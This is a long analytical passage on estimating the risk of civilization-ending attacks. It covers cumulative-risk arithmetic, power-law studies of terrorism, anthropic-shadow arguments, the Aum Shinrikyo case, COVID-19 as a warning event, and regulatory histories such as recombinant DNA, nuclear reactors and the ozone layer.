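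For example, suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every 20 years. The yearly risks add up to about 0.29, and the chance of surviving forever is about 75%. Nearly all the danger comes in the first century, and the risk after that lowers the chance of survival by less than one percentage point.

Ruin can be certain eventually even if the risk falls every year. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, so humanity will eventually be ruined. But the sum grows so slowly that humanity would have an 87% chance of lasting a million years. A government deciding what to do this century can learn very little from that eventual certainty alone. It needs to know how large the risks are and how quickly they are changing.

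The finite sum also gives a reason to accept some risks of ruin, contrary to the advice of Taleb and colleagues. Suppose one policy keeps the risk at 0.1% a year forever, and another starts at 1% but halves it every 20 years. The steady policy is ten times safer at first. After about 300 years, however, the chance of having survived is higher under the second policy, while the chance under the steady policy keeps falling towards zero. *Existential Risk* makes a similar point with a rocket in mid-air. The crew could burn fuel more slowly by hovering, but they would crash when it ran out, so they do better to burn it faster and reach space. Ord calls the corresponding goal for humanity existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. However, people can use this reasoning to excuse almost any present danger by promising later reductions in risk that they may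 fail to achieve.

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ also assumes that the exposures are independent. Nuclear tests were not independent in their risk of igniting the atmosphere, because they all depended on the same physics. If the first explosion could not ignite the air, a second one like it could not either. Bostrom calls the first atomic explosion the first existential risk that people created, because decision-makers could not rule out ignition with the knowledge they had, although it later proved to be physically impossible. If the scientists had put the chance of ignition at 1 in 1,000, applying the formula to the more than 2,000 nuclear tests carried out since would wrongly give humanity only a 14% chance of having survived them.

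Attacks fall somewhere between these two cases. If a type of weapon cannot work, a thousand attempts are no more dangerous than one. If it can work, each new team is another chance for someone to build it correctly, so the risk accumulates.

### How likely is a first success?

The probability of a first success depends on how many people try and how often an attempt works. One attempt every ten years, each with a 1% chance of ending civilization, gives

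1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% per century

This is close to a figure from the British government's 2006 Stern Review on climate change. According to *Existential Risk*, the review assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction, or 9.5% a century, when it worked out how much weight to give the future. The same paper mentions an informal poll of mainly academic experts on global catastrophes. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 19%, though the paper warns that they may not represent the wider field. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, including one in thirty from engineered pandemics.

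None of these figures directly tests the premise. Stern's number was an assumption, and the others are judgements. They cover accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks. The premise is also about what would happen without prevention, and people already prevent a good deal of harm. Ord's estimate allows for humanity taking the dangers more seriously than it does now, so his figure would be higher without that response.

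Bostrom's own argument that an attack is likely starts from future inventions. *Existential Risk* compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that is easy to make, does extremely widespread harm and has no effective defence. If people keep drawing without global coordination, surveillance or restrictions on dangerous information, they risk eventually drawing a black ball, and somebody will then use it. This is another argument from repeated exposure, with the same gaps. The urn may contain no black balls, or earlier discoveries may provide the defences needed against later ones.

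The premise is therefore plausible but unproven for attacks that could end civilization. It is stronger for a weapon that many people could build than for one that needs a large state programme, because the likelihood of an attack depends heavily on the number of attempts. The premise does not require near certainty. Nobody can insure civilization, and even a chance of a few per cent per century is higher than the chance most people would accept of their own house burning down in a year.

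### Would tiny probabilities forbid everything?

Critics of extreme caution object that almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster. If governments had to prevent even the smallest chance of ruin, they would have to forbid all new experiments and perhaps the old ones too.

Taleb and colleagues reply that some chances are practically zero. The Earth has gone through natural variations every day for about three billion years without being destroyed, so people need not treat ordinary natural events as threats of ruin. They also exclude many other cases by distinguishing local harm from harm that spreads. Car crashes, for example, kill more than a million people a year but don't spread from one continent to another. The reply is much weaker for a pathogen that somebody designed last year, because it has no long record of safety.

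Whether tiny probabilities are a problem also depends on how one counts the loss. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which a government could sensibly ignore. But if extinction would also prevent the lives of a quadrillion future people, and those lives count, the same chance amounts to a loss of about 1,000 expected lives. A government might then spend a great deal to remove a danger that somebody had merely imagined. In a note, *Existential Risk* acknowledges that extremely small chances and infinite values remain unresolved problems for theories that add up value in this way.

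One old solution is to ignore probabilities below a threshold. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating a chance of one in ten thousand as zero, because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such men did not worry about it. Applying a threshold to each action separately fails, as the ruin argument predicts, because small risks accumulate. Ten thousand experiments that each carry a risk of one in 20,000 would all pass Buffon's test, but together they have a 39% chance of causing the disaster. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to a whole policy over a century. Ten thousand experiments with a risk of one in a billion each would still pass, since their combined risk is only one in 100,000. A threshold can be useful even if its exact value is somewhat arbitrary, as with speed limits.

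Some advocates of caution avoid probabilities altogether by using the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Jon Elster discussed the rule in *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power* (1979) and judged the worst consequence of nuclear power to be worse than that of fossil fuels. On that judgement, maximin favours fossil fuels. Someone who thinks that burning them could cause a runaway climate disaster would get the opposite answer from the same rule.

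Maximin also gives no guidance when every option could end in extinction, because every option then has the same worst outcome. Bostrom prefers to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, a rule he calls maxipok. Applying it requires estimates of how much each policy changes the risk, including the risks that prevention itself creates. A worldwide surveillance system built to stop a one-in-a-billion attack would add far more risk than it removed if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a permanent tyranny.

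## What smaller attacks reveal about larger ones

Societies might be able to learn from smaller attacks what they would otherwise learn only from a failure they would not survive. The case for prevention depends partly on the premise that they cannot. Terrorists have carried out thousands of smaller attacks, and the countries they hit survived to study the results. Those results may be enough to estimate the danger of a very large attack if it is just a rarer version of a small one, but they may help very little if it works in some other way.

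### Estimating the chance of another 11 September

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were, given the record of other terrorist attacks. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They used the 2,749 deaths in New York as the size of the 2001 attacks, then removed the event from the data so that it could not raise its own estimated probability. The deadliest remaining attack was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people in 2007.

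They fitted a curve only to attacks that killed at least ten people, about 8% of the total, because the frequency of small attacks matters little for estimating large ones. Their main curve was a power law, in which

chance that an attack kills at least x people ∝ 1 ÷ x^(α − 1)

The estimated value of α was about 2.4. On this curve, attacks become about 25 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Given roughly 1,100 attacks with at least ten deaths, one would expect about 44 with at least a hundred and fewer than two with at least a thousand.

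With so few large attacks in the data, a single fit could be badly wrong. Clauset and Woodard therefore drew a new set of attacks at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and fitted the curve again. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results. The average chance that any one attack would be as deadly as 11 September was 2.7 in 100,000, so the chance of at least one in the whole period was

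1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 30%

Two other curves fitted the data about equally well, so they reported those results too:

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, for attacks with ten or more deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, with the starting point also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

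They concluded that 11 September was not a statistical outlier, and that the processes behind the largest attacks may not differ fundamentally from those behind ordinary ones. That seems right for attacks of this size, but the percentages are uncertain. When they looked only at international attacks, 12% of the data, the estimated chance of an attack that large rose from 30% to 48%. Both estimates can't be right, because a large international attack can't be more likely than a large attack of any kind. They conflict because the curve for international attacks has a fatter tail.

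Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September between 2012 and 2021. If terrorists continued to carry out about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance was 19% to 46%, depending on the curve. At 400 attacks a year, it was 4% to 12%. No attack in those years killed that many people, though Islamic State murdered more than a thousand military recruits at Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014. This is a weak test of the forecast, because even the 46% estimate meant such an attack was less likely than not.

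The journal published the study with several responses. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) reports that some respondents doubted that attacks are independent of one another and come from an unchanging process. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard had conceded much of this. They defended their assumptions only for the whole world over long periods, and noted that the data include only attacks that got past the police and security measures of the time, so their forecast assumes that prevention will keep working about as well as it did.

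### Why a short record usually looks too mild

The death tolls of terrorist attacks are fat-tailed, like those of wars. Under the power law with α = 2.4, the average for attacks that kill at least ten people is

10 × (α − 1) ÷ (α − 2) = 10 × 1.4 ÷ 0.4 = 35 deaths

Only about one in 240 of these attacks kills more than 500 people, but such attacks account for a fifth of all the deaths. If a country has suffered a hundred attacks, there is about a two-thirds chance that none of them killed more than 500 people. In that case, its recorded average will be about 28 deaths per attack. Officials who plan around that average will underestimate the expected deaths per attack by a fifth, even though they calculated the average correctly.

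In the other third of cases, one huge attack may push the recorded average far above 35. These errors would cancel out across many countries with independent histories. But each government has only one history to study, and it will usually be a mild one.

Fatter tails make this worse. Clauset and Woodard estimated α at 1.93 for international attacks, and when α is 2 or less the formula has no finite average, so the average in the data tends to rise as the record gets longer. Cirillo and Taleb faced the same problem with wars and epidemics.

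### When the large attack works differently

Extending the curve to an attack that kills all eight billion people gives a worthless estimate. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law puts the chance of such an attack at about one in 18 billion a year. Most of the attacks behind the curve involved explosives, guns or fire, and no truck bomb could kill everyone. A contagious pathogen might, but terrorists have never caused a pandemic, so the data can't be used to estimate the chance of one.

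A hypothetical example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that one deadly attack in 100,000 uses a pathogen that kills 100 million people. A record of 13,274 deadly attacks would then have an 88% chance of containing no such attack, in which case a statistician would fit the same curve as before. But these rare attacks would raise the average death toll by 1,000 per attack, nearly thirty times the 35 deaths that the curve gives for attacks killing ten or more.

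Clauset and Woodard acknowledged that no model of how the largest attacks come about has predicted anything well at the global scale, and that this is especially troublesome for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Small attacks are more informative about the people involved than about the weapons. A group that wants to start a plague has to recruit members, raise money, rent buildings and avoid the police, just as bombers do. The history of ordinary terrorism therefore helps estimate how often people try to kill large numbers of strangers and how often somebody stops them. It is much less useful for estimating the most damage that a weapon terrorists have not yet used could do.

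### What survivors can infer from having survived

People can compile a record of past catastrophes only if they survived them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the most destructive events look rarer than they are. The paper mainly covers natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, but the same reasoning would apply to any event that could kill everyone.

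Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets. In a given period each has a chance P = 0.5 of a giant eruption, and the inhabitants have a chance Q = 0.1 of surviving one. Eruptions hit 500 planets and leave survivors on 50 of them. The other 500 planets have no eruption. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50 have an eruption in their past, or one in 11. In general,

share of survivors with a catastrophe in their past = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

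The true chance of an eruption in this example is 5.5 times the frequency survivors see. If Q is 0.01, about 1% of survivors will find an eruption in their past. If Q is zero, none will, however often eruptions happen. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that nobody should have any confidence in estimates from history of how likely an event is if it would certainly wipe out humanity. Other evidence can help, such as a count of the asteroids now in orbit, because it does not depend on which impacts the Earth has survived.

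In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the formula but not the conclusion. He points out that the formula starts from a known P and gives what survivors will probably see, whereas survivors know what they have seen and want to estimate P. He argues that their long survival is evidence that P is low, and that this evidence exactly cancels the bias.

Suppose a planet has survived eleven periods with one eruption, and Q is again 0.1. Its inhabitants want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Only about 0.14% of planets survive eleven periods at the higher rate, compared with 39% at the lower rate, so survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among planets that survive, however, exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about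 72 to 1, though someone who ignored the chance of survival would favour the higher rate.

The same result holds for any numbers. The probability of a particular history of n periods with k eruptions, all of them survived, is

(PQ)^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) = Q^k × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k)

The factor Q^k is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't affect which value fits best. The rest is the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n flips, and the best-fitting P is k ÷ n, the observed frequency.

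Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, whose species would have survived whatever happened on Earth. She could have found Earth dead, but she finds it alive, with a certain number of eruptions in its past, and she can clearly use that history to estimate the risk. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same history. He couldn't have found his own planet dead, but Thomas sees no reason why that should change the history's value as evidence.

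Some of this depends on contested theories about how people should reason from their own existence. Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about the paper, drew a long discussion of these theories. Trammell, a commenter, found that survival lowers the estimated risk under both of the best-known theories. Lukas Finnveden replied that the two give slightly different answers if there are several inhabited planets. He thought a real shadow effect would probably require people to compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of history, which he called a wild assumption. Toby Crisford had already argued against the effect in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, though he described himself as extremely uncertain.

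Thomas has the stronger argument in this dispute. Survivor bias gives analysts no reason to multiply a historical estimate by 5.5 or any other factor. But his argument offers little reassurance about human attacks, because the relevant history is short. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had carried a constant 3.6% annual chance of wiping everyone out, humanity would have had only a 5% chance of surviving this long. Risks above that level therefore look unlikely, but a 3.6% annual risk would still leave humanity only about a 2.5% chance of surviving the next century. The risk has also changed over time, and the hundreds of thousands of years before anyone could alter a virus provide no evidence about what people will do now that they can.

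### Aum Shinrikyo

Statistical studies reduce each attack to a date and a death toll, but a detailed investigation of one group can reveal how it chose its weapons and what went wrong. On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (1999).

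The sect had tried to use disease first. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes that effort, drawing on interviews that former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig and his colleagues held with members of the sect, some of them on death row. Danzig's team published its findings in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report from the Center for a New American Security.

Aum grew out of a yoga studio and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse, then decided that his followers should hasten it. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. That year its members drove around spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice.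 In 1993 the sect tried anthrax, again without harming anybody.

These attempts showed both Aum's intent to kill on an enormous scale and its incompetence. By then it had few moral inhibitions left, having already murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby son. It had millions of dollars to spend, a medical doctor and a programme head who had done doctoral work in virology, but it probably never possessed a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Bleek thinks that even with one, it would have faced several more obstacles to a successful attack.

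Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from Aum's difficulties. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of the literature on terrorism with unconventional weapons, notes that both those who discount the danger and their opponents cite the case. One failure is weak evidence of how likely success is. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that such a group has a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. After one failure, the odds in favour of the lower figure move only from 50–50 to about 53–47, because failure was likely either way. A success would have shifted the odds a hundredfold towards the higher figure. The details of how Aum failed are more informative than the fact that it failed, but they come from one eccentric group using the methods of the early 1990s.

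The case is more instructive about detection, because the authorities had several warnings before the sect attacked the Tokyo subway. In 1990, police arrested three of Aum's leaders for a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant there. The sect took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which interrupted the programme for about two years. In 1993, people living near one of the sect's buildings complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling from the air. Police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. In June 1994, Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, and investigators spent months suspecting a local man whose wife had been badly injured.

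Even afterwards, Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had hurt people. Apparently nobody questioned the key members in detail about the biological programme until Danzig's team did so years later. The biological programme may well have been the more important of the two for judging the risk of a much larger attack.

Attackers also draw lessons from such episodes. After his repeated failures, Asahara decided that the United States had exaggerated the power of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda drew nearly the opposite lesson in 1999, writing that his organisation had become aware of these weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Governments that publicise a warning event to win support for prevention cannot control which conclusion the next group reaches.

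The subway attack did not make forecasts of larger ones accurate either. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior American politicians and scholars predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. More than thirty years after Tokyo, no terrorist attack of this kind has come close to the toll of 11 September. This is evidence that such attacks are harder than the forecasters believed, but it does not show that they are impossible. Bleek warns that a failed attack may be a sign of a more successful one to come, since Aum kept trying and worked to correct its mistakes.

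### COVID-19 as a warning event

COVID-19 is the best available evidence on how modern societies cope with a new contagious disease. Nobody has shown that it was an attack, and American intelligence agencies judged in 2021 that the virus was not a biological weapon. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021, roughly 0.2% of humanity. Bostrom's 15% threshold for civilizational devastation is nearly eighty times higher.

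Before COVID-19, planners could only guess how quickly a vaccine could be developed and whether people would stay at home to slow the spread. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and on 2 December Britain authorised the first vaccine to have completed large trials. This took less than eleven months, far less than for any earlier vaccine. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to cut the time to 100 days, which would save many lives in a similar pandemic but might be too slow for a faster one. In the earlier example of a disease whose cases double every four days, the authorities had only about seven weeks to act, so a vaccine that took 100 days would come too late unless people slowed the spread in the meantime. It is somewhat encouraging that people in many countries stayed at home during COVID-19 and brought R below 1, at least for a while.

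It is much less clear how people would behave in a deadlier pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 1% or fewer of the people it infected, and most nurses, lorry drivers and power station engineers went on working. If a disease killed 30%, fear might slow its spread much more effectively, but it might also keep so many people at home that food and electricity ran short. An attacker could make matters worse by releasing a pathogen in many cities at once, which would remove the few weeks' notice that countries far from Wuhan had. COVID-19 therefore doesn't show whether a designed disease would do more or less damage than a simple calculation implies.

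Governments acted on the warning. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up in 2022, pays for laboratories and disease surveillance in poorer countries. In 2024 the WHO's members strengthened the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries report outbreaks, and added a higher alert level for pandemics. The changes came into force in September 2025. In May 2025 the members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but they postponed its most disputed part, an annex on how countries will share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Countries could not ratify the agreement until they had settled the annex, so the agreement was still not in force six years after the first outbreak.

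Some of the response had begun to weaken by then. The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, and did so a year later. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that had been ready first in 2020. Its officials said the vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. Whether or not they were right, the cancellations reduced investment in a technology whose speed was among the pandemic's most useful discoveries.

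The official inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19 found in its first report, published in 2024, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its plans assumed influenza. A country that learns from a warning event can prepare well for a repeat of it but remain poorly defended against a different danger. A government that now stockpiles for a second COVID-19 could make the same mistake.

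### Whether warnings lead to lasting policy

Political scientists call a sudden, rare and harmful event a "focusing event" when it draws the attention of the public and officials to a problem at the same time. Thomas Birkland compared several kinds in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that attention often changes little without an organised group that already has a solution to promote. Engineers and seismologists used each American earthquake to press for safer buildings. No comparable group campaigned after hurricanes, which did less to change national policy. The grounding of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska in 1989 pushed Congress to pass, within seventeen months, an oil-spill law that its members had argued over for more than a decade.

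A near miss can even make people more careless. In experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, 2008), people who learned that earlier missions had narrowly escaped failure made riskier choices than people who had no such information. They apparently treated the escapes as successes. False alarms can also do harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and hundreds of them developed a rare nerve disorder. The episode made it harder for officials to call for quick action later.

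The same issue has arisen in AI policy. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) observes that many researchers expect a "warning shot" will be necessary before costly safety measures become politically possible. Nuclear and public health authorities developed their emergency arrangements over decades of practice, and Mengesha doubts that AI governance has that much time. The paper therefore proposes that companies and governments write down in advance what they would do in specified emergencies, so that they don't first discuss it during one. The attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to change its controls within weeks, but nobody can know yet whether those changes will last.

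Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid a disaster. When they do not know the threshold for disaster, their contributions collapse, even though they understand the stakes and would all prefer to cooperate. Similarly, after a warning event, governments may be convinced that a danger exists without knowing how close they are to the point of no return, and each may then wait for the others to pay.

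Relying on a warning is dangerous for a simpler reason too, because the warning has to come first. Suppose survivable warnings arrive w times as often as the catastrophe itself, and a share s of them lead to policy that would prevent it. If the events arrive independently and at random, the chance that the catastrophe comes before an effective warning is

1 ÷ (1 + ws)

If there are nine warnings for every catastrophe and every warning produces lasting policy, the chance that a catastrophe comes before any such policy is 10%. If only one warning in three produces lasting policy, the chance rises to 25%. One practical lesson of Birkland's research is that having proposals ready before an attack increases this share, s.

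Governments have much less influence over w, and for some weapons it may be low. Bombs come in every size, so a country will probably suffer many small explosions before a very large one. Contagious diseases are different because an outbreak's final size changes sharply around R = 1. Below that threshold, a release may cause a handful of cases that doctors never connect with an attack, just as Aum's neighbours and the police failed to connect the smell from its building with anthrax. Above it, the first release anyone recognises could be the one that spreads around the world.

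## Ways to learn without suffering the worst case

A society cannot count on a survivable warning before a catastrophe, but it can sometimes produce the information such a warning would provide. It can let people try something dangerous under conditions that keep the worst possible harm small, study what goes wrong, and loosen the conditions only as it learns more. This is slower than plain trial and error, but it forbids much less than a rule requiring proof of safety first.

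Morone and Woodhouse found American regulators doing roughly this. They had expected to find that the government had botched the control of toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and threats to the atmosphere, but in most of these cases officials had improvised sensible tactics without noticing that the tactics fitted together.

### The system step by step

Combined, the tactics make a procedure with six steps:

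1. Protect against the worst error. Limit what a disaster could do before anyone knows how likely it is.
2. Err on the side of caution. While the danger is uncertain, prepare for something worse than the likely case.
3. Test. Provoke failures deliberately, on a small scale, instead of waiting for them.
4. Learn from experience. Look for mishaps that happen despite the precautions, and correct their causes.
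5. Set priorities. Study the gravest or commonest dangers first, because nobody can study them all.
6. Tighten or relax the rules as the uncertainty shrinks.

Ordinary trial and error consists mostly of step 4. The steps before it keep the errors affordable.

Regulators can protect against the worst error in several ways. They can ban an activity, ban only its riskiest forms, or limit how much of it they allow. They can also add backups so that a mistake does not start a disaster, contain the disaster with a barrier, or reduce the harm to its victims. Morone and Woodhouse considered containment the ideal because it removes the potential for catastrophe, but it was usually unattainable.

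A rule can be too cautious to be workable. The Delaney Clause, an American law, forbids adding to food any substance that causes cancer in animals, however weak the effect or small the amount. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, they found questionable chemicals in virtually all foods, and by the 1980s regulators rarely applied the clause.

Regulators can set priorities without ranking dangers exactly. To choose which chemicals to examine first, the US Environmental Protection Agency looked at how much of each one companies made, how people came into contact with it, and whether its structure resembled that of a known carcinogen. This will miss some dangers, but an agency can't examine more than 60,000 chemicals at once.

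### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research, which moves genes from one organism into another, came closest to the full system. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed putting DNA from an animal tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium infected a laboratory worker and spread, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to postpone the experiments that seemed most hazardous, and they did. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

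The guidelines banned six classes of experiment, including the deliberate release of altered organisms and the transfer of drug resistance to organisms that cause disease. All other experiments required containment in proportion to the possible hazard. Physical containment for the riskier work meant air locks, showers and equipment to decontaminate the air. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, usually a strain called *E. coli* K-12. The two barriers tend to fail for different reasons, since a broken air filter does not help a weakened bacterium survive in a person's gut.

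With these protections in place, scientists tested the danger. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, and the bacteria all died within days. Another study followed 64 people who worked with the strain for two years, using only standard precautions, and never found it in their stools. If each worker had a 5% chance of carrying the strain, a study of this size would find no carriers only about 4% of the time, so a rate that high is unlikely. But if the chance was 1%, the study would find none about half the time, so it can't rule out a rate that low.

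Investigators also tried to make something dangerous on purpose by inserting the DNA of a virus into *E. coli* and giving the altered bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it caused illness much less often than the virus alone. Most biologists found this reassuring, though a few critics replied that the one combination that caused illness was a new route to infection.

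The NIH relaxed its rules as the results came in. It lowered the requirements for K-12 experiments in 1978, exempted most of them in 1981, and by the spring of 1982 no longer had a category of forbidden experiments.

Critics suspected that scientists had united to protect their own research, and that the NIH could not be impartial about work it paid for. Morone and Woodhouse thought self-interest probably played some part but could not explain the whole outcome. The Atomic Energy Commission also funded the technology it regulated, yet experts argued about reactors for decades. Morone and Woodhouse thought the main difference was that biologists could contain and test the hazard. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, allows for a less flattering interpretation, in which so little was known that the decision to proceed was a gamble that happened to succeed. The tests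 count against that interpretation, but some experiments went ahead before the results were in, and their safety depended on the containment.

### Reactors that outgrew their containment

Nuclear engineers also began with containment. In the late 1940s they put reactors in remote places. When a laboratory near Schenectady, New York, wanted to build one closer to town, its scientists proposed enclosing the whole facility in a gas-tight steel sphere. By the late 1950s every American reactor design had to include a containment building that could withstand the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident regulators thought could really happen.

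The largest reactor running in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts, but by 1966 utilities were ordering reactors six times as powerful. If one of these lost its cooling water, its core might melt and burn through the floor of the building. Engineers considered stronger buildings and devices to catch the core, but none could guarantee containment. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission decided to rely mainly on preventing meltdowns, with wider safety margins and more backup systems.

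Prevention requires much more knowledge than containment does. If the containment building is certain to hold, engineers need to know only how violent the worst accident could be. To prevent every meltdown, they have to foresee every sequence of faults that could lead to one. They did not foresee the sequence that occurred at Three Mile Island. Regulators had concentrated on dramatic failures such as the rupture of the largest cooling pipe, but this accident began with a maintenance error and a small valve that stuck open. The instruments showed the valve as closed, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency supply. Part of the core apparently melted. The containment building, the older safeguard, still trapped most of the radioactive material that escaped from the fuel, although nobody could guarantee any longer that it would.

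Small experiments helped answer particular questions about reactor safety, but tests could not settle how safe large reactors were. In the early 1950s, engineers feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable, so they let it boil in small experimental reactors and found that the reactors stayed stable. A full meltdown, however, could follow many different courses, so even several deliberate meltdowns might prove little. A 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT estimated the chance of the worst plausible accident at one in a billion per reactor per year. The American Physical Society objected that the uncertainties were so large that a serious accident could be considerably more likely or more harmful than the study estimated.

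The worst reactor accident so far happened at Chernobyl, where the reactor had no Western-style containment building. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that roughly 35 people died soon afterwards and that the radiation is projected to cause about 4,000 later cancer deaths. It compares this with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal plant pollution in the United States in 2010. A few decades are too short to measure the risk of very rare accidents, but the record so far suggests that the harm from a reactor accident is bounded even when prevention and containment both fail.

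### The ozone layer

Scientists cannot enclose the atmosphere or experiment on a second one, so the warning about the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, had to come from theory. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the stratosphere and break apart in ultraviolet light. Each chlorine atom they release could destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

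Ozone levels vary naturally by as much as 25% from day to day, so most scientists doubted that measurements could reveal a loss until about 5% of the ozone was gone. Instead, they tested the steps in the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. Measurements from weather balloons showed CFCs in the stratosphere in the predicted amounts, decreasing with height at the predicted rate. Laboratory experiments showed that ultraviolet light splits the molecules and releases chlorine. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC spray cans but not the use of CFCs in refrigerators, which lacked good substitutes. Morone and Woodhouse describe this as a way to buy time, since it gave partial protection cheaply while research continued.

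Estimates of the eventual ozone loss then fell. The National Research Council put it at 16.5% in 1979, at 6 to 12% in 1982, and about a year later at only 2 to 4%. The danger began to seem exaggerated. But in 1985 British Antarctic Survey scientists reported that October ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. The theory had identified the cause correctly, but even the most refined models failed to predict where the damage would be worst, because they left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the extremely cold air over the pole.

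Governments acted quickly after that. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It provided for regular scientific reviews, and later meetings agreed to phase the chemicals out completely by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

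The world could recover from its mistake because the damage built up over decades and a small number of companies could make substitutes for CFCs. A fast-spreading pathogen would leave much less time to correct an error in the models.

### Calculating what nobody can try

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had to rely on calculation to judge whether it could ignite the atmosphere, because they could not set fire to a small part of the air to see whether the fire would spread. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, a year after the first test. A nuclear fire in air would keep burning only if fusing nitrogen nuclei released energy faster than the hot air lost it. They made assumptions that favoured ignition, for example about how readily nitrogen nuclei react, and still found that the air would lose energy faster than it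 gained it. They nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

For the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the bomb's designers made another kind of calculation, a best estimate of the yield. They wrongly left out the isotope lithium-7, which made up about 60% of the lithium in the bomb. Fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, which is excellent fuel for a hydrogen bomb.

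An estimate built on pessimistic assumptions can absorb many small errors, because its conclusion fails only if they add up to more than the safety margin, which a best estimate lacks. But neither kind is safe against a process that nobody thought to include, as happened with lithium-7 and the Antarctic clouds. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord observes that the bomb's designers got one of these two major calculations right and the other wrong. Two cases are far too few to establish an error rate, but they are a reason to be cautious about other such calculations.

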